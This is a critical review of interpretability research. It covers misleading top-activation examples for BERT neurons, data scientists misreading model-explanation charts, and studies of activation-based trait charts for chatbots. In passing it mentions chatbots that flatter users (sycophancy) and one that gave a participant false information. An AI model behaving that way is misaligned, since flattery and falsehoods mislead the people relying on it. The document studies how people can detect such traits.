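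They then tried 198,085 sentences from novels. In the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. The model and the neuron were the same throughout. Someone who had seen only the Quora list would have had no reason to expect the neuron to respond strongly to the sentence about Everton.

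For example, suppose each sentence is represented by only two numbers. Questions about songs are at (5, 3) and other Quora questions at (1, 3), while Wikipedia sentences with dates are at (5, -3) and other Wikipedia sentences at (1, -3). Ranking by the first number puts songs at the top for Quora and dates at the top for Wikipedia, even though that number is 5 for both. Songs and dates differ only in the second number, which isn't used in the ranking.

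Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which collection it came from, so the collections occupy different regions of the space. They also found that sentences on similar subjects sit close together within a region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to share a subject, even if the direction doesn't represent that subject.

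Pairs of annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. A convincing pattern is therefore not evidence that a neuron is special, because random directions produce them about as often. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

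The annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40 sets. A person exploring alone has no one else's judgments to compare with their own.

Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences in each collection into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. This trend held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance. If the bands were in random order, a pair would show the trend in one collection about 1 time in 60, and in all four about 1 time in 13 million.

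The illusion may be weaker for features, which are meant to respond to one concept. But the "plant" feature in ConceptViz also responded to a factory, which suggests that the illusion doesn't disappear.

### Showing more than the top examples

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets. A display could do this by default, with separate lists from websites, encyclopedias, novels and code. If the lists for a feature don't match, the user can see the problem immediately.

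A display can also sample the whole range of activations. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the feature pages on Neuronpedia include a histogram of randomly sampled activations next to the top examples. Users can see from the histogram that most activations are much weaker than those in the top examples, but not which texts produce the weak ones.

The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature using up to ten of its top texts and up to five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations, for a maximum of 30. To test the description, it also includes texts in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature responds. Such near misses would help people too. If a feature supposedly responds to songs, a sentence about a poem that doesn't activate it is more informative than an eleventh sentence about a song.

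Not all methods follow these practices. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating feature descriptions, ranks each feature's stored examples by their highest activation and keeps up to 12.

Sampling the full range of activations is not enough if all the texts come from one collection. In the example with two numbers, the Quora questions with weaker activations would still contain no sentences with dates. If a display used several collections but showed only the top texts from each, users could not tell whether the pattern holds at ordinary levels of activation.

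Two other additions would be easy to make. A display could show the top examples for a random direction next to those for the feature, so users could see how convincing a meaningless list looks. It could also flag texts that appear on many lists. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top examples for 56 neurons. Someone who browses a few dozen neurons could easily mistake these repeated oddities for something important to the model's computation.

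### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

People with professional experience can also accept a chart too quickly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used two popular tools for explaining predictions in *Interpreting Interpretability*. The study predates nearly all the explorers in the earlier sections. Its charts show how much each input, such as age or education, raises or lowers a prediction, rather than showing activations. One tool displays a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complicated model.

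The researchers first watched 11 people at a large technology company work with a model that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000, based on the 1994 US census. They had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age. Missing values are commonly filled in with the average like this. The change caused a spike at 38 in the chart for age.

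Only four of the 11 participants showed suspicion about the spike. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate test on the data, found the same thing and felt reassured. But the error was in the data, so the test was bound to give the same result as the chart.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or doubt as noticing one. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

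The average overstates how much the charts helped. Ten people realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Neither conclusion requires a close reading of a chart. The charts showed signs of the other four problems, but participants caught those problems in only 11 of 44 chances.

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less confident in the explanations or less willing to put the model into use.

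Only 1.9% to 5.6% of people, depending on the type of chart, accurately described what the score axis measured, and about half misunderstood it completely. Many of the others just repeated the label. This is a demanding test, because a person can correctly compare the lengths of two bars without being able to define the unit. People's confidence in reading the charts had some basis, since those who felt more confident also did better on multiple-choice questions about them (r = 0.49).

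Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust these tools. Their evidence that people misread the charts is good, but neither study had a group without charts, so they can't show that the charts increased trust. In the first study, trust in the tool hardly changed with use. Some survey respondents said they would use the model because its performance figures were good, which is a sensible reason unrelated to the charts.

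People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests that clearer axis labels alone wouldn't solve the problem. The participants who noticed the spike at 38 had some idea of what a normal relationship between age and income looks like. A beginner looking at a grid of activations has no such expectation, so an error may not stand out.

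### From activations to a sunburst chart

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a more recent display for ordinary users who write their own system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its personality. Before the user starts chatting, a chart summarizes the chatbot's activations by showing how empathetic, sycophantic (flattering), funny or toxic the chatbot is likely to be.

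To measure empathy, the researchers generated five pairs of opposite system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for deep understanding and the other for detachment. They combined each prompt with 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, and used a small Llama model to generate 400 replies. Another model checked whether each reply showed the intended trait, and the researchers discarded those that did not.

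They then averaged the activations over the empathetic replies and over the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. If the averages were (4, 3) and (1, -1), the direction for empathy would be the difference, (3, 4). A real direction in this model has thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The program scores a new system prompt by measuring how far the activation at the prompt's last token points along this direction. If the activation is (2, 1), its dot product with (3, 4) is 10, and dividing by the direction's length, 5, gives a score of 2. The program then divides this score by the highest score from a set of prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If the highest score was 4, the chart shows empathy at 50%.

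The sunburst chart arranges these scores in a circle. Each trait has a wedge that extends further out as its score rises. Desirable traits are in a green sector, harmful ones in a red one and neutral ones in a grey one, so the user can see the overall shape at a glance.

The researchers checked the scores by having another model write system prompts with five levels of each trait. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, but only 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This check shows that the scores reflect the traits requested in a prompt, but not how the chatbot then behaves, which is what the user wants to know.

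### Eleven of fifteen traits

Karny and colleagues tested the interface on 80 people recruited online, 42 of whom saw the chart. Each participant wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, predicted the chatbot's traits and chatted with it for up to ten minutes. Participants could go back and revise the prompt.

On average, people's predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. Everyone made these predictions before the chart appeared, so the display did not cause the errors. The researchers present the errors as a reason to provide a display.

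The number overstates the problem somewhat. The 15 traits are opposite ends of only eight scales, so someone who overestimates how funny a chatbot will be will usually also underestimate how serious it will be, and both errors count. People's predictions also correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had some idea which prompts would produce more of a trait.

Some of the gap may come from comparing two different scales. A rating of 8 out of 10 for empathy converts to 0.6, because 5 is neutral. A prompt's score of 0.6 means it achieved 60% of what the most extreme prompts did. A person could correctly expect a clearly empathetic chatbot, choose 8, and be counted wrong because the prompt scored 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that their rating scale may have made people's predictions look too extreme.

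The chart did not change how people worked. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their final chatbots had similar scores. People made so few revisions that a difference had little chance to appear. Changing a prompt erased the conversation, which may have discouraged them from making more revisions.

People liked the chart, though, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again 6.05. After the chat, they reported more trust in their chatbot than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13, p = 0.042).

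Even the increase in trust is uncertain. The more direct test compared how much each group's trust changed from before the chat to after it, and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). The increase in trust was also the only result among ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. Multiplying that p-value by four, to correct for the four questions both groups answered after the chat, gives 0.17.

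### Why more trust is not more understanding

Even if the chart did raise trust by half a point, that would be an improvement only if the chatbots were trustworthy. If half of them flattered their users, an equal rise in trust across all of them would leave people with flattering chatbots worse off, and nobody would be better at telling which kind they had. If people understood their chatbots better, trust would fall among those with flattering chatbots and rise among the rest.

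One participant asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that these traits scored low, and then received false information from the chatbot. In this case, the right response to the chart was to trust the chatbot less. A group average can't distinguish such useful distrust from ordinary disappointment.

Participants also never predicted the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether their predictions improved. Their confidence that they could predict unintended behaviour was about the same in both groups. Karny and colleagues argue that transparency can still be valuable because it supports informed consent. But informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, which a trust rating doesn't measure. The self-ratings of PatchLens users and of people who learned about transformers from a video had the same weakness, as they were high compared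 with their quiz scores.

### A larger follow-up

The same team has since reported a better result in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). In that study, 246 people each had two ten-minute chats with a larger Llama model. Nobody saw a chart in the first chat. In the second, a third of participants still had no chart, a third had a chart based only on the system prompt, and a third had one that updated after every message and tracked how each trait changed.

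Participants rated six traits before and after each chat, and the researchers compared these ratings with the scores from the model's activations. People with either chart gave ratings closer to the average score over the conversation than people without one (p = 0.008). The effect was modest, since if errors are roughly normally distributed, a random person with a chart would be closer than a random person without one about 60% of the time. The updating chart worked better than the fixed one (p = 0.037).

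In this experiment, people without a chart became more trusting and more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, while people with a chart showed no significant increase in either. The researchers suggest that the charts tempered overconfidence, which would be a benefit, but a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other are not enough to show that the groups differ.

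The main difficulty is that the correct answers were the same scores that the charts displayed, which gave people who saw a chart an advantage over those who didn't. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not just copy a number, because they had to judge the whole conversation. This is a fair point about the updating chart, but people could still do well by remembering roughly where each wedge had been, without knowing why the chatbot had changed or what it would do next.

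One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. This counted as a large error because the empathy score calculated from the model's activations was negative after every message. The participant had ignored the chart and judged the replies, which the researchers agree read as supportive on the surface. The activations may have reflected a coldness that didn't show in the text, or the participant may have been right about the chatbot's behaviour and the score wrong, since the program calculates it before the model starts writing its reply.

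The first chat, in which nobody had a chart, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. After ten minutes of reading replies, people's ratings were further from the scores than their predictions had been. The replies may have misled them, but the same thing would happen if the scores tracked visible behaviour poorly. In simulated chats with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average, while those designed to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66.

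Independent readers could help settle this by rating the transcripts without seeing the charts or scores. If their ratings agreed with the scores, the people who saw the charts would have learned something about the chatbot; otherwise, they would have learned mainly to agree with the chart.
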